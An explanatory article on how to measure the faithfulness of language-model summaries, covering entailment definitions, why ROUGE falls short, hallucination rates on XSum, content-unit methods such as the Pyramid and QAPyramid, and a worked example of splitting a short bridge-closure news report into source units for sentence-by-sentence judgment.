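# Measuring the faithfulness of language-model summaries with human sentence-by-sentence entailment judgments

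## What does it mean for a summary to be faithful to its source?

Automatic summarisation uses software to shorten a document while keeping its most important information. Extractive systems copy passages from the document, while abstractive systems, which include today's language models, write new sentences. These sentences can read well and stay on topic but still contain something the document does not support. Researchers call such content hallucination. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a news article about Brady Olson, a teacher who tackled a student gunman at his school. The machine-written summary wrongly described Olson as the one who opened fire.

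One way to measure how often this happens is to have people read a summary one sentence at a time and judge whether the source document (the text that the system summarised) supports each sentence. The score is the share of sentences that pass. It depends on what counts as passing, and everyday words like "accurate" and "correct" don't help much in defining that, because they conflate two different standards.

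### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful to the extent that its source supports its content. Faithfulness differs from factuality, which is truth about the world, whether or not the source mentions it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopt this distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, but note that some researchers treat the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms equivalent.

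Faithfulness differs from factuality because it depends only on whether the source supports the summary. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reprints a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article was written before the election and describes Sadiq Khan as Goldsmith's likely main rival, so the summary "Sadiq Khan won the London mayoral election" would be true but unfaithful. If a travel article wrongly gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the summary "Sydney is Australia's capital" would be faithful but false.

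Researchers disagree about whether a summary may include true information that is not in its source. Maynez and colleagues accept hallucinated content if it is factual and improves the summary, and they point out that a good sports report draws on the writer's understanding of the game. Ji and colleagues find that most researchers are more cautious, because a reader cannot verify the added material from the source. A faithfulness score does not settle this disagreement. The sentence about Khan counts as unfaithful under the score, and anyone who welcomes true additions needs a separate check of their truth. The score's advantage is that an annotator can, in principle, make every judgment using only the source.

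### Entailment, contradiction and neither

"Supports" is still a loose term, and the usual way to make it more precise is entailment. A source entails a sentence if, on an ordinary reading, the sentence must be true when the source is true. A source contradicts a sentence if the sentence must be false when the source is true. Often neither holds, and the standard label is then "neutral".

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, asked crowd workers to write three sentences for each line of text: one that was definitely correct (entailment), one that might be correct (neutral) and one that was definitely incorrect (contradiction). The resulting collection, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs. One line describes children who tend gardens and gain a new appreciation of the land and their community. The sentence "All of the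 children love working in their gardens" is neutral because it is plausible, even likely, but the line does not establish it. A summary sentence of that kind is not entailed by its source.

The "must" in the definition is weaker than logical necessity. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) find counterexamples to each of a series of logical definitions. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly imply "There are Algerians in France", since Paris could have come to belong to another country, yet any ordinary reader accepts the inference. Strict implication can also be too permissive, since a self-contradictory text strictly implies every sentence.

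So researchers define entailment by what readers would infer. The best-known definition comes from NIST's *Textual Entailment Search Pilot Task Guidelines* (2009), written for a competition that the US standards institute ran. Under this definition, a text entails a sentence if a typical reader would infer that the sentence is most likely true. Korman and colleagues object that this is too broad. If John enters a raffle with a million tickets, he has most likely lost, but "John entered a raffle" does not entail "John lost". They instead ask whether a typical reader would be justified in inferring the sentence itself, not just that it is very likely true. This comes closer to the "must" used here. Their definition also works when the source is wrong, since a reader can properly infer from "The moon is made of green cheese" that the moon is made of cheese without believing either.

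Readers have background knowledge, so they may judge whether a sentence is true instead of whether the text entails it. To guard against this, the NIST guidelines allow a sentence to be entailed by the text together with background knowledge, but not by background knowledge alone. A passage about global warming shrinking the permafrost entails that ice is melting in the Arctic, because a reader who knows what permafrost is can infer this from the passage. The sentence about Khan's victory fails the same test because a reader who accepts it does so from memory, without any support from the article.

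It is harder to say where permissible knowledge ends. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) discusses a source in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects his sixth green jacket, and a summary that says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers will take this as a new claim unless they know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. The paper adds a label, Out-Dependent, for sentences that the source does not entail alone but does entail when combined with knowledge of the world. Averaged over models, about 9% of the machine-written sentences in its data received this label. The definition also covers sentences that world knowledge would entail without the source, so the Khan sentence and the Masters sentence get the same label, although the NIST rule separates them.

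### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

A summary sentence can be unfaithful because it distorts information in the source or because it adds information the source doesn't contain. Maynez and colleagues call the first error intrinsic hallucination and the second extrinsic hallucination.

Durmus, He and Diab (2020) give an example of an intrinsic error in *FEQA*. The source reports that the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, died a few weeks after her 117th birthday. In the generated sentence, she died on March 5, 1898. The date and the death are both in the source, but the system combined them wrongly. Ji and colleagues give an example of extrinsic content. Their source mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started. In the summary, China has started them, although the source doesn't mention China. Extrinsic content can also be true. One system in the study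 by Maynez and colleagues added the year 2016 to the London election, which was correct but wasn't in the article.

Ji and colleagues define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in a way that matches the entailment labels, with intrinsic meaning contradiction and extrinsic meaning neutral. The examples in Maynez and colleagues do not fit this definition. They class "former London mayoral candidate", said of Goldsmith, as intrinsic because it misuses terms from the article, but their complaint is that the article does not confirm the description, which makes it neutral. Durmus and colleagues use "hallucination" only for absent information and call the rest "contradiction". An intrinsic rate from one study may therefore not be comparable with an intrinsic rate from another.

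The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are still in use. *TrueBrief* (2026), a method for making small language models more faithful, relies on deliberately damaged summaries, with altered entities as intrinsic errors and inserted ungrounded information as extrinsic ones. The distinction doesn't affect a score based on entailment, since both kinds of sentence fail, but it is useful afterwards for working out what a system is getting wrong.

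### Why ROUGE does not measure faithfulness

For most of the past two decades, researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, a family of word-overlap measures introduced by Lin (2004). The basic version calculates the fraction of n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) in a human-written reference summary that also occur in the machine's summary. The calculation does not use the source document.

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) gives an example of a summary that contradicts its reference but scores close to the maximum on word overlap. The reference is "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and the summary is "I am not writing my paper in Vancouver". The summary contains all seven of the reference's words and five of its six word pairs, so recall is 100% for single words and 83% for word pairs. Lin's own paper contains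 a similar example. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same word-pair score. ROUGE-L, a variant that rewards words in the right order, gives them 0.75 and 0.5, but 0.5 is still high for a sentence that reverses killer and victim.

Overlap scores also penalize accurate rewording. In an example about the Apollo 11 mission in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025), a factually wrong answer scores higher than a correct one because it reuses the reference's phrases, while the correct one uses synonyms. Language models reword freely, and *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) attributes the poor match between overlap scores and human judgments to the models' fluency and variety.

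ROUGE matched human judgments of faithfulness poorly even before the current models. Wang and colleagues compared ROUGE with human judgments of consistency with the source, using a correlation on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, single-word ROUGE reached 0.29 and word-pair ROUGE 0.18. On BBC articles the figures were 0.13 and 0.09. Maynez and colleagues used a rank correlation and got 0.20 for single-word ROUGE and 0.43 for an automatic classifier that estimates whether the source entails the summary. At that level the classifier is hardly a substitute for a human judge, but unlike ROUGE, it compares the summary with the source.

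Better word matching would not fix all of these problems, because a reference summary may itself contain information the source does not support. A system that reproduces that information raises its ROUGE score by being unfaithful. In the best-known dataset of BBC articles, most reference summaries contain unsupported information.

### The 2020 study of XSum summaries

That dataset is XSum, which pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Maynez and colleagues randomly sampled 500 articles from its test set and paired each with its human reference summary and the outputs of four systems, for a total of 2,500 article-summary pairs. The annotators were fluent in English and completed special training and two pilot rounds first. Three annotators reviewed each pair, under strict instructions to ignore the summary's general quality, and marked each span that the article did not support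 as intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in it.

| Source of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen (recurrent network that can copy words) | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| TranS2S (Transformer without pretraining) | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 20.7% |
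| BertS2S (Transformer with pretraining) | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Human reference | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 23.1% |

Even the best system produced a faithful summary only about a quarter of the time. The hallucination rates are also conservative because annotators had to agree unanimously, and a majority vote could only have raised them.

In a second round, annotators checked the hallucinated machine summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to test whether the added content was good background knowledge. Mostly it was not, as all three annotators accepted as factual only about 6% of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination across the four systems. BertS2S did best here too, with 7.8% of its summaries unfaithful but factual, which raised its share of summaries that were faithful or factual to 34.7%.

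The row for human references shows why these figures should not be quoted as the general hallucination rate of summarisers. An XSum reference is the introductory sentence of the BBC article, and the "source" is the rest. Journalists put names and dates in the introduction that they do not repeat, so systems trained on XSum learn from summaries containing information that is missing from the source. Durmus and colleagues, who had crowd workers judge single sentences, found the effect within one model design. BertSum averaged 95% on faithfulness when trained and tested on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 61% when trained and tested on XSum.

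The systems in the table are also outdated, and no current model behaves like them. Ding and colleagues put hallucination at about 6% of sentences for GPT-5, a 2025 model. They used different documents and labels, so the drop from over 70% does not measure progress.

### The procedure in three steps

Every XSum summary is one sentence long, so the share of faithful summaries equals the share of faithful sentences. Longer summaries need a rule for combining the judgments of individual sentences, and the method examined here has three steps.

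1. List the source units. An annotator breaks the source document into content units, short statements of one piece of information each, such as "the bridge closed on 3 March".
2. Judge each summary sentence. Annotators decide whether the source units, taken together, entail it. A strict version of the test appears in *Averaging Bias* (2026), in instructions for a language-model judge: the source must support or trivially entail every factual claim in the sentence, so a single wrong date sinks it.
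3. Compute the percentage entailed. If the source entails three of a summary's four sentences, the score is 75%.

The full procedure combines steps from different studies, none of which ran it from beginning to end. Wang and colleagues carried out the judging and averaging, but without a list of source units. They showed annotators one summary sentence at a time next to the whole article, asked for a yes or no, took the majority of three votes on each sentence and averaged over the summary. The NIST task combined short content units with entailment judgments, but its units came from human-written summaries, and its annotators searched the news articles for sentences that entailed those units.

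## How do annotators divide a source document into content units?

Researchers first wrote content units to measure how much of a human-written reference summary a machine summary conveys. They have argued for two decades about how big a unit should be. Annotators who list the units of a source document use the rules developed for that earlier task and face the same unresolved problems.

### The Pyramid method

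Until 2004 the Document Understanding Conference, NIST's yearly comparison of summarisation systems, scored each machine summary against a single reference summary. Software cut the reference into pieces, and assessors judged how far the machine summary expressed each one. The pieces ranged from a bare noun phrase to a long sentence with several clauses. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) report in *The Pyramid Method* that the assessors had trouble deciding when a summary matched a piece.

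In the method Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), annotators compare several reference summaries of the same material and look for information that recurs. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, the annotators compare four sentences about the Lockerbie bombing, one from each of four summaries. All four sentences convey that two Libyans were officially accused of the bombing, whether the wording is "accused" or "indicted", so this becomes a unit with a weight of 4. Three of them date the indictment to 1991, which gives a second unit with a weight of 3. The annotators divide the rest of the four sentences into nine other units.

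A summary's Pyramid score is the total weight of its units divided by the largest total possible for a summary with the same number of units. Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The best possible four-unit summary contains both units of weight 4 and two of weight 3, for a total of 14. A summary with one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one that is not in the pyramid has a total weight of 10, so it scores 10/14, or 0.71. The unit outside the pyramid adds nothing whether it is a minor detail from the source or made up, so a Pyramid score cannot replace a faithfulness score.

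The definition of a unit is deliberately loose. A unit is no bigger than a clause but can be as small as a single modifier, because writers may express the same information in a word or a phrase. Annotators split information that appears in more than one summary as finely as needed to isolate what the summaries share, and they split information that appears in only one summary into clauses. The units therefore depend on which summaries the annotators have. Four 100-word summaries yielded 34 to 40 units, and ten yielded about 60. Passonneau and Nenkova doubted in an earlier technical report, *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (2003), that any absolute definition could specify what level of detail annotators should use.

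Two people can still produce similar units under such a definition. Nenkova and Passonneau each annotated the same four summaries about a crisis at Philippine Airlines and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The scores from their two annotations did not differ significantly. They had invented the method, so this is close to a best case. In 2005, untrained volunteers agreed less on the second step, finding the units of a finished pyramid in machine summaries. Nenkova and colleagues report alphas between 0.49 and 0.68 for six pairs of volunteers, who worked under time pressure.

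Passonneau later studied five pairs of pyramids that annotators had built independently. Her paper, *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (2006), argues that how much agreement an annotation needs depends on how it will be used. By that standard, two lists of source units can differ in wording and number and still be good enough if they lead to the same verdicts on summary sentences.

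### Cheaper pyramids and smaller units

Building a pyramid takes experts a long time. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, gave the work to crowd workers instead. For each reference summary, two workers each extracted eight statements. The researchers asked for brief statements that each focused on a single fact, captured important information and relied on the text alone. After software removed duplicates and overlong sentences, about 51 units remained per topic, and the researchers used a sample of 32. Experts had listed an average of 105 per topic.

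The crowd version also drops the merging and weighting of units. A fact that several references mention is more likely to enter the sample, sometimes more than once, which has roughly the same effect as weighting it. On data from 2006, the resulting system scores correlated with the expert Pyramid scores at 0.74, compared with 0.60 for experts' overall ratings of the summaries. On data from 2005, both correlations were 0.81. But on some of the harder topics, the 32 units seemed to miss important information, and systems lost points they deserved.

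Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, wanted smaller units that would leave the judge less to interpret. They build each atomic content unit around one "atomic fact", a piece of information that needs no further splitting to make the judge's task unambiguous. They acknowledge in a footnote that a practical definition may be impossible. Under their guidelines, the writer makes one unit from the main information in each sentence's main clause, then adds a unit for each other fact, repeating only as much of the main clause as that fact needs.

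One of their reference summaries, which describes a football match in three sentences, yields nine units, including "Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty", "David Ospina is a goalkeeper" and "Oscar is Brazilian". A summary by BRIO, a 2022 system, conveys seven of the nine, omitting that the clash between Ospina and Oscar happened inside the box and that Didier Drogba replaced Oscar. The idea of atomic facts is hard to apply consistently. In this list, "David Ospina clashed with Oscar" and "David Ospina clattered Oscar" are separate units, although they describe the same collision.

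Liu and colleagues wrote all the units themselves, about 21,800 in 150 hours. They proofread one another's early work, and after that one person handled each summary. In a trial, several people wrote units for the same summaries, and crowd workers then looked for those units in machine summaries. The crowd workers agreed with one another about equally well regardless of who had written the units. In the main study, the crowd workers' agreement was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha. These results suggest that people can use the units reliably, but they do not establish that two writers would produce the same list.

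Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) make this gap their main complaint in *QAPyramid*, arguing that without a systematic definition, the content and size of units vary from one annotator to the next. They replace free-form units with question-answer pairs. Software finds each predicate in the reference summary, usually a verb, and an annotator writes the questions that the sentence answers about it. Each pair records one relation to the predicate, such as who acted or what they acted on. One reference in their data says that a British firm developed a malaria vaccine, while the machine summary says only that the vaccine took 30 years to develop. The machine summary lacks the atomic content unit "British firm developed the vaccine" but contains the pair that identifies the vaccine as the thing developed. In 21% of cases, a machine summary contained only some of the pairs for a predicate. The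 references averaged 17 pairs each, compared with 11 atomic content units for the same texts.

QAPyramid has the clearest rule of these methods for where one unit ends and the next begins. Two further annotators checked every question-answer pair and agreed with each other 90.7% of the time. This figure makes the method look slightly more reliable than it is, because the checkers reviewed finished pairs instead of writing their own, and workers had to agree with their peers more than 85% of the time to stay qualified. Because the method relies on predicates, it also missed content in sentences without verbs, such as "Lewis Hamilton over half-a-second clear of team-mate Nico Rosberg". This was the main reason about ten of the 500 summaries ended up with fewer than five pairs, and the researchers wrote pairs for those summaries by hand.

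### Taking units from the source

Passonneau and Nenkova suggested in 2003 that people's judgments about the content of the source texts might give an inventory of units as useful as one drawn from reference summaries. The source is the natural place to find units for a faithfulness score because it is the only permitted evidence, but using it makes the list much longer.

Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* that 64-word reference summaries in one news dataset have 10.6 human-written units on average, and 21-word summaries in another have 4.8. At that rate of one unit for every four to six words, a 600-word article would have roughly 100 to 140 units. Listing them would take one person between 40 minutes and an hour at the pace of Liu and colleagues, about 25 seconds a unit. This estimate may be too low. Nenkova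 and Passonneau cite an earlier study in which van Halteren and Teufel found 256 distinct "factoids" in 50 summaries of a single 600-word text, though some of these generalised or implied others.

Source documents also don't come with their content ranked by importance. A reference summary contains only what its writer thought worth including, and a pyramid refines this by counting how many writers included each unit. A source document mixes its main points with background and passing detail, so annotators must either list everything or decide for themselves what is important. In *HighRES* (2019), for example, judges highlight the salient parts of a document under a word limit. A list of important units is suitable for measuring coverage, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a sentence is unfaithful.

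A list of content units must be exhaustive if annotators are to mark a summary sentence "not entailed" without checking the source again. They can mark a sentence "entailed" using only the units that establish it, but "not entailed" means that nothing in the whole document supports it. Suppose an article about a bridge closure mentions near the end that a bus operator expects delays, and the annotator leaves this off a list of important units. A summary sentence about the delays would then have no support in the list, and a faithful sentence would be counted as a hallucination.

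A short list can also occasionally lead annotators to accept a sentence that the full document contradicts. Suppose an article reports that a bridge has closed, but its last paragraph says that the bridge has reopened. If the list omits that paragraph, the remaining units would still support "The bridge is closed". A study that has to use a short list should treat it as a guide to the document and have annotators return to the full text before they reject a sentence, or when a correction elsewhere could matter.

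Source units are in one respect easier to write than the units in a pyramid, where each unit counts toward the score and splitting one changes it. Annotators pool source units as evidence instead of scoring them, so the exact size of a unit matters less than whether splitting a sentence loses information. For example, "The city closed the bridge on 3 March" follows equally well from one unit that gives both the closure and its date or from two units that give them separately.

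### Key facts in UniSumEval

Since a complete list takes so long to write, one shortcut is to have a language model draft it. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) did this in *UniSumEval* for 225 source texts from nine domains, including news, government reports, medical papers and meetings. Their unit is the "key fact", a concise sentence that conveys one key piece of information and names at most two or three entities. GPT-4-turbo proposed key facts for each text, three other models voted on them, and the researchers dropped any that a majority rejected. This left an average of 8 candidates per short text and 14 per long one.

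In the final selection, three crowd workers judged whether each candidate was significant, factually correct and relevant to the source. To help them with long texts, software highlighted the 30% of source sentences that most resembled the candidate. The workers removed about 6% of the candidates, reducing the total from 2,673 to 2,509. Their agreement averaged 0.88 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that the researchers chose because nearly all the answers were the same. Agreement was lowest for science fiction, at 0.67, and highest for reports, at 0.98.

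Workers could reject a key fact, but this procedure had no step for adding one that the models had missed. The final lists average 11 key facts for texts that average 2,092 words. At one unit for every four to six words, an exhaustive list would have at least 350. Lee and colleagues used the key facts to measure completeness (the share of key facts that a summary conveys) and conciseness (the share of summary sentences that convey a key fact), and the lists suit that purpose. They cannot show that a summary sentence lacks support. To judge faithfulness, workers instead checked 8,133 summary sentences against the source text.

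UniSumEval thus contains both parts of the method, source units and human judgments of single sentences, but keeps them in separate tasks. Other recent studies are further from the method. Ding and colleagues had annotators judge each summary sentence against the source document, with software highlighting relevant passages, but used no list of units. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, two people judged atomic facts and agreed well (about 0.80, corrected for chance) on the task labelled faithfulness. However, the facts came from the machine's minutes, and the annotators compared them with human-written minutes. They judged whether the writer had thought each fact worth recording, so a true statement that the minute-taker had left out would fail.

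*VeriFact* (2025) offers a better method for correcting a machine's draft, although its units come from chatbot responses rather than source documents. Four annotators reviewed 1,168 extracted facts, two per fact. They added context to incomplete facts and wrote in any that were missing. The researchers kept the two annotators' versions separate, tested extraction systems against each, and averaged the results, which avoids assuming that there is one correct list.

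How much correction a draft needs depends on the model and the text. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts audited 46 machine-written facts from 20 sentences of medical conclusions. They found 96.4% of the facts faithful to the sentence, and judged that the facts covered the whole sentence in 98.0% of cases. Redundancy was the weakest result, with 90.5% passing. These results are good, but they come from a small sample of single sentences, and a model has more chances to leave something out when the document is long.

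Nawrath and colleagues compared human-written units with units from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and rated the two about equally well written and free of hallucination. The human units worked better as input to an automatic scorer of individual summaries. On a dataset of very short summaries, scores based on them had a correlation of 0.70 with human Pyramid scores, compared with 0.58 for scores based on GPT-4's units. This comparison favours the human units because the human Pyramid scores were also based on them.

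### Rules for writing source units

Most of the detailed rules come from work on splitting machine-written text into claims, and they are often written as instructions to a language model. With a few changes, human annotators can apply them to source documents. The short news report below is used as an example.

> The city closed the Alder Street bridge on 3 March after inspectors found cracks in two of its eight supports. About 12,000 vehicles cross it each day. The council engineer said repairs were expected to take six weeks and cost $2 million. A bus operator said diversions would add ten minutes to some journeys.

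*CREDENCE* (2026), a method for breaking text into checkable claims, requires each unit to be a single, simple declarative sentence. The third sentence of the report therefore becomes two units, one for the length of the repairs and one for their cost. Each unit must also keep every name, date and number, and add nothing new. A unit saying that the other six supports are sound would break this rule, because that is not in the report and the inspectors may not have finished.

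*CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, tells its model to split a statement until it has no smaller parts that could separately be true or false. Splitting goes too far when it breaks up a phrase whose words only make sense together. One of CLATTER's own examples splits a sentence about a motorcycle parked by "paint chipped doors", and one of the resulting facts is "the doors are paint".

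Conjunctions need more care in a source than in a claim. CREDENCE splits "A because B" into two units, A and B, and drops the "because". If these units serve as evidence, a judge will find no support for a summary that correctly gives the reason. The annotator should therefore add a unit for the link, in the source's own terms. For example, if a source states that the city closed the bridge after inspectors found cracks, a reader will probably take the cracks to be the reason, but the annotator should keep "after" and leave that inference to whoever judges the summary.

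Splitting a sentence can also remove the context that made its pronouns clear. Decontextualisation puts back the information each unit needs to stand alone, and *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes it as the complement of splitting. The test in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) is whether a reader can understand the unit in isolation and whether its meaning in isolation matches its meaning in context. "About 12,000 vehicles cross it each day" fails this test until "it" becomes "the Alder Street bridge".

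The source does not always contain the missing detail. *TriQua* (2026), a method for evaluating factuality, rejects a unit that contains a vague reference if the source makes its meaning clear, but accepts the unit if the source is equally vague. The bus operator's "some journeys" is vague in the report, so the unit keeps that wording. An annotator who wrote "some bus journeys" would be adding a guess, though a reasonable one, to the list of evidence.

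Annotators must keep the small words that limit a statement when they split it into units. Without its negation, the football unit "Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty" would mean the opposite of its source. Hedges are easier to lose because the sentence still looks right without them. If "Repairs are expected to take six weeks" becomes "Repairs will take six weeks", the list will support a summary that is more certain than the report. "About", "would" and "some" limit the other sentences in a similar way.

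The same principle applies to attribution. CREDENCE tells its model to keep the reporting verb and never to rewrite a reported intention as an event. In the bridge report, "said the council engineer" applies to both the duration and the cost, so it has to appear in both units. The person who judges the summary sentence, not the annotator who lists the units, should decide whether the summary may omit the attribution and state the estimate directly.

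### The units of the bridge report

With these rules, the report yields eight source units.

1. The city closed the Alder Street bridge on 3 March.
2. The Alder Street bridge has eight supports.
3. Inspectors found cracks in two of the Alder Street bridge's supports.
4. The city closed the Alder Street bridge after inspectors found cracks in its supports.
5. About 12,000 vehicles cross the Alder Street bridge each day.
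6. The council engineer said that repairs to the Alder Street bridge are expected to take six weeks.
7. The council engineer said that repairs to the Alder Street bridge are expected to cost $2 million.
8. A bus operator said that diversions would add ten minutes to some journeys.

Another careful annotator might write a different number of units. The report has 54 words, about the same length as the reference summaries for which Liu and colleagues averaged 11 units and Zhang and colleagues averaged 17 question-answer pairs. Someone who followed CLATTER's test strictly would split unit 1, since the city could have closed the bridge on another day. Units 1 and 4 overlap because unit 4 has to mention the closure to say what came before it. Neither keeping unit 1 whole nor allowing the overlap changes what the list as a whole entails.

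Unit 5 keeps the report's present tense, which suggests that vehicles are still crossing a closed bridge, although the figure presumably describes normal traffic. Changing the wording to "crossed the bridge each day before the closure" would be sensible editing, but it would add the annotator's interpretation to the evidence.

A second person can check that the list is exhaustive by crossing off each word or phrase in the source that a unit accounts for. This borrows a rule from the Pyramid method, in which Nenkova and Passonneau assigned every word of a summary to some unit. In the bridge report, "after" would remain if the annotator had left out unit 4, and "about" would remain if unit 5 had given the traffic as exactly 12,000. The checker then compares each unit with the source to catch anything the annotator added.

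## How does an annotator decide whether a sentence is entailed?

The annotator now has a list of source units and must label each sentence of the summary. Entailment is hard to judge in one step when a sentence is long, so it helps to ask four smaller questions in order. Does the sentence state a fact? Which source units bear on it? Do those units together imply all of it? Does its wording add certainty, scope or causation that the units lack? No single study sets out these four questions as a procedure, but each has a counterpart in a published labelling scheme.

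Some evidence suggests that a series of small decisions works better than one large one. *CogniBench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of having annotators label sentences from chatbot dialogues. Annotators agreed 91.5% of the time when they picked one label from a list, and 96.2% when they answered a sequence of questions, moving to a stricter one only if the sentence had passed the one before. With the sequence, they also needed help or correction about half as often, 13 times per 500 sentences instead of 25. These are raw percentages from one comparison, and dialogues are not summaries, but the result is consistent with people finding a compound question hard to hold in mind.

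### Does the sentence state a fact?

Some sentences in a machine-written summary state nothing that a source could support. Ding and colleagues label sentences such as "would you like to learn more?" No-Fact. They also use the label for notes that a model adds about its own work, such as an explanation that it left out Mo Farah's 2016 gold medal because the medal was unrelated to the main points. That note contains facts, but it isn't part of the summary.

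Commentary raises a similar problem. The short-story summaries studied in *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) often end with a line like "Overall, this is a story about love and how it overcomes obstacles." The researchers label such sentences N/A because these interpret the story and do not report an event.

Annotators should set aside sentences that make no factual claim instead of marking them entailed. Otherwise, a system could raise its score by padding its summaries with pleasantries. A sentence is exempt only if nothing in it could be false. Ding and colleagues discuss a summary that opens with "a concise summary of the passage" and then gives the topic as the 2014 Man Booker Prize shortlist. This looks formulaic, but it specifies the year, which the source describes only as the prize's 46th.

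The annotator also has to work out what the sentence means in context. A summary sentence that begins "It will reopen" could be about a bridge or a road, depending on the sentence before it. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) use a list of error types that includes pronouns with a wrong or missing antecedent. An annotator who sees each sentence in isolation cannot catch these errors, so the earlier part of the summary should stay visible while the annotator labels each sentence.

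### Which units bear on it?

Next, the annotator collects every unit about the same people, things or events as the sentence, including any that count against it. This takes seconds with the eight units of the bridge report, but with a long document it is the slowest part of the job, according to Ding and colleagues, whose highlighting software was meant to speed it up. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave its annotators a similar tool.

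Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, went further and showed annotators a debate between language models. One model, the Advocate, argues that the summary sentence is faithful and cites numbered source sentences. A second, the Skeptic, argues that it is not and names the type of error. A third checks both arguments against the source and proposes a label. The annotator sees all of this before deciding. When a tool shows only one verdict, there is a real danger that annotators will simply endorse it. Showing both sides is meant to prevent this, though the third model's proposed label brings back some of that danger.

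It helps to have annotators write down the evidence they used. Ding and colleagues required both the evidence and the reasoning for sentences labelled unfaithful. If the source units are numbered, the record can be as short as "units 1 and 4", and a second annotator can see at once whether a disagreement is about the evidence or about what follows from it.

### Do the units together imply the whole sentence?

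Summaries save space by combining information from different places, so an annotator who compares a sentence with one unit at a time will reject many good sentences. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a BBC article about the airline Lufthansa. The summary sentence says that Lufthansa has launched a new legal challenge against a strike by its pilots, and that the strike could lead to more than 1,000 flights being cancelled. The article's first sentence reports that Lufthansa lost an appeal in a labour court and is making another legal challenge, but doesn't mention pilots or a strike. Its second sentence reports a pilots' strike that will affect around 100,000 passengers, but doesn't mention a legal challenge. Only the two sentences together establish that the airline is challenging its pilots' strike.

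The summary sentence is still not entailed, because the article doesn't support the figure of 1,000 flights. The only cancellation figure it gives is "more than 60" at Lufthansa's subsidiary Eurowings, and those cancellations come from a separate dispute with cabin crew. An annotator who checked one unit at a time would have chosen the right label for the wrong reason, and would have rejected the sentence even without the invented figure.

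This kind of fusion is common. By the same paper's estimate, between 18% and 48% of summary sentences draw on more than one source sentence, depending on the dataset. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences lie outside a five-sentence window. In summaries of US government reports, 64% of fused sentences combine material spread over 15 sentences or more. The figures are rough because the researchers identified the source sentences by word overlap, but they are a good reason to pool the units before judging.

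Pooling is also risky because a sentence can take every piece from the source and still combine them wrongly, like the one that says the world's oldest person died on the day she was born. The annotator should therefore ask whether all the units could be true and the sentence false. The answer is clearly yes for that sentence. For the first half of the Lufthansa sentence, it is hard to describe a situation in which both source sentences are true and the airline is not challenging the strike.

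The annotator has to check whether every part of the sentence is entailed. *Averaging Bias* reports a manual audit that found unsupported claims in some sentences that people had labelled faithful.

### Does the wording add certainty, scope or cause?

A summary sentence can describe the right events and get every name and number right, yet still be stronger than its source. Ding and colleagues tell language-model judges that a summary sentence may be weaker or less certain than the document, but that if any part of it is stronger or more certain, they should consider the label for fabricated content. Human annotators can use the same rule. For example, a summary can change "3 March" to "March", because anything that happened on 3 March happened in March, but changing "March" to "3 March" adds a detail that the document doesn't support.

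Dropping a detail usually weakens a statement, but it strengthens a negative one. If a source says that the city did not close the bridge on 3 March, a summary that says the city did not close the bridge makes a much broader claim. An annotator can also catch this error by asking whether the units could be true and the sentence false, since the city might have closed the bridge on 4 March.

Scope is the range of things that a statement covers, and it tends to grow when a summariser removes qualifiers such as "some", "most" or "in two cases". A summariser can also add a causal claim by changing a conjunction, for example by writing "because" where unit 4 of the bridge report has "after". The report gives only the order of events, though most readers would accept the change. Annotators will disagree about such cases unless the guidelines settle them in advance. *Averaging Bias* instructs its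 language-model judge to decide all doubtful cases against the sentence.

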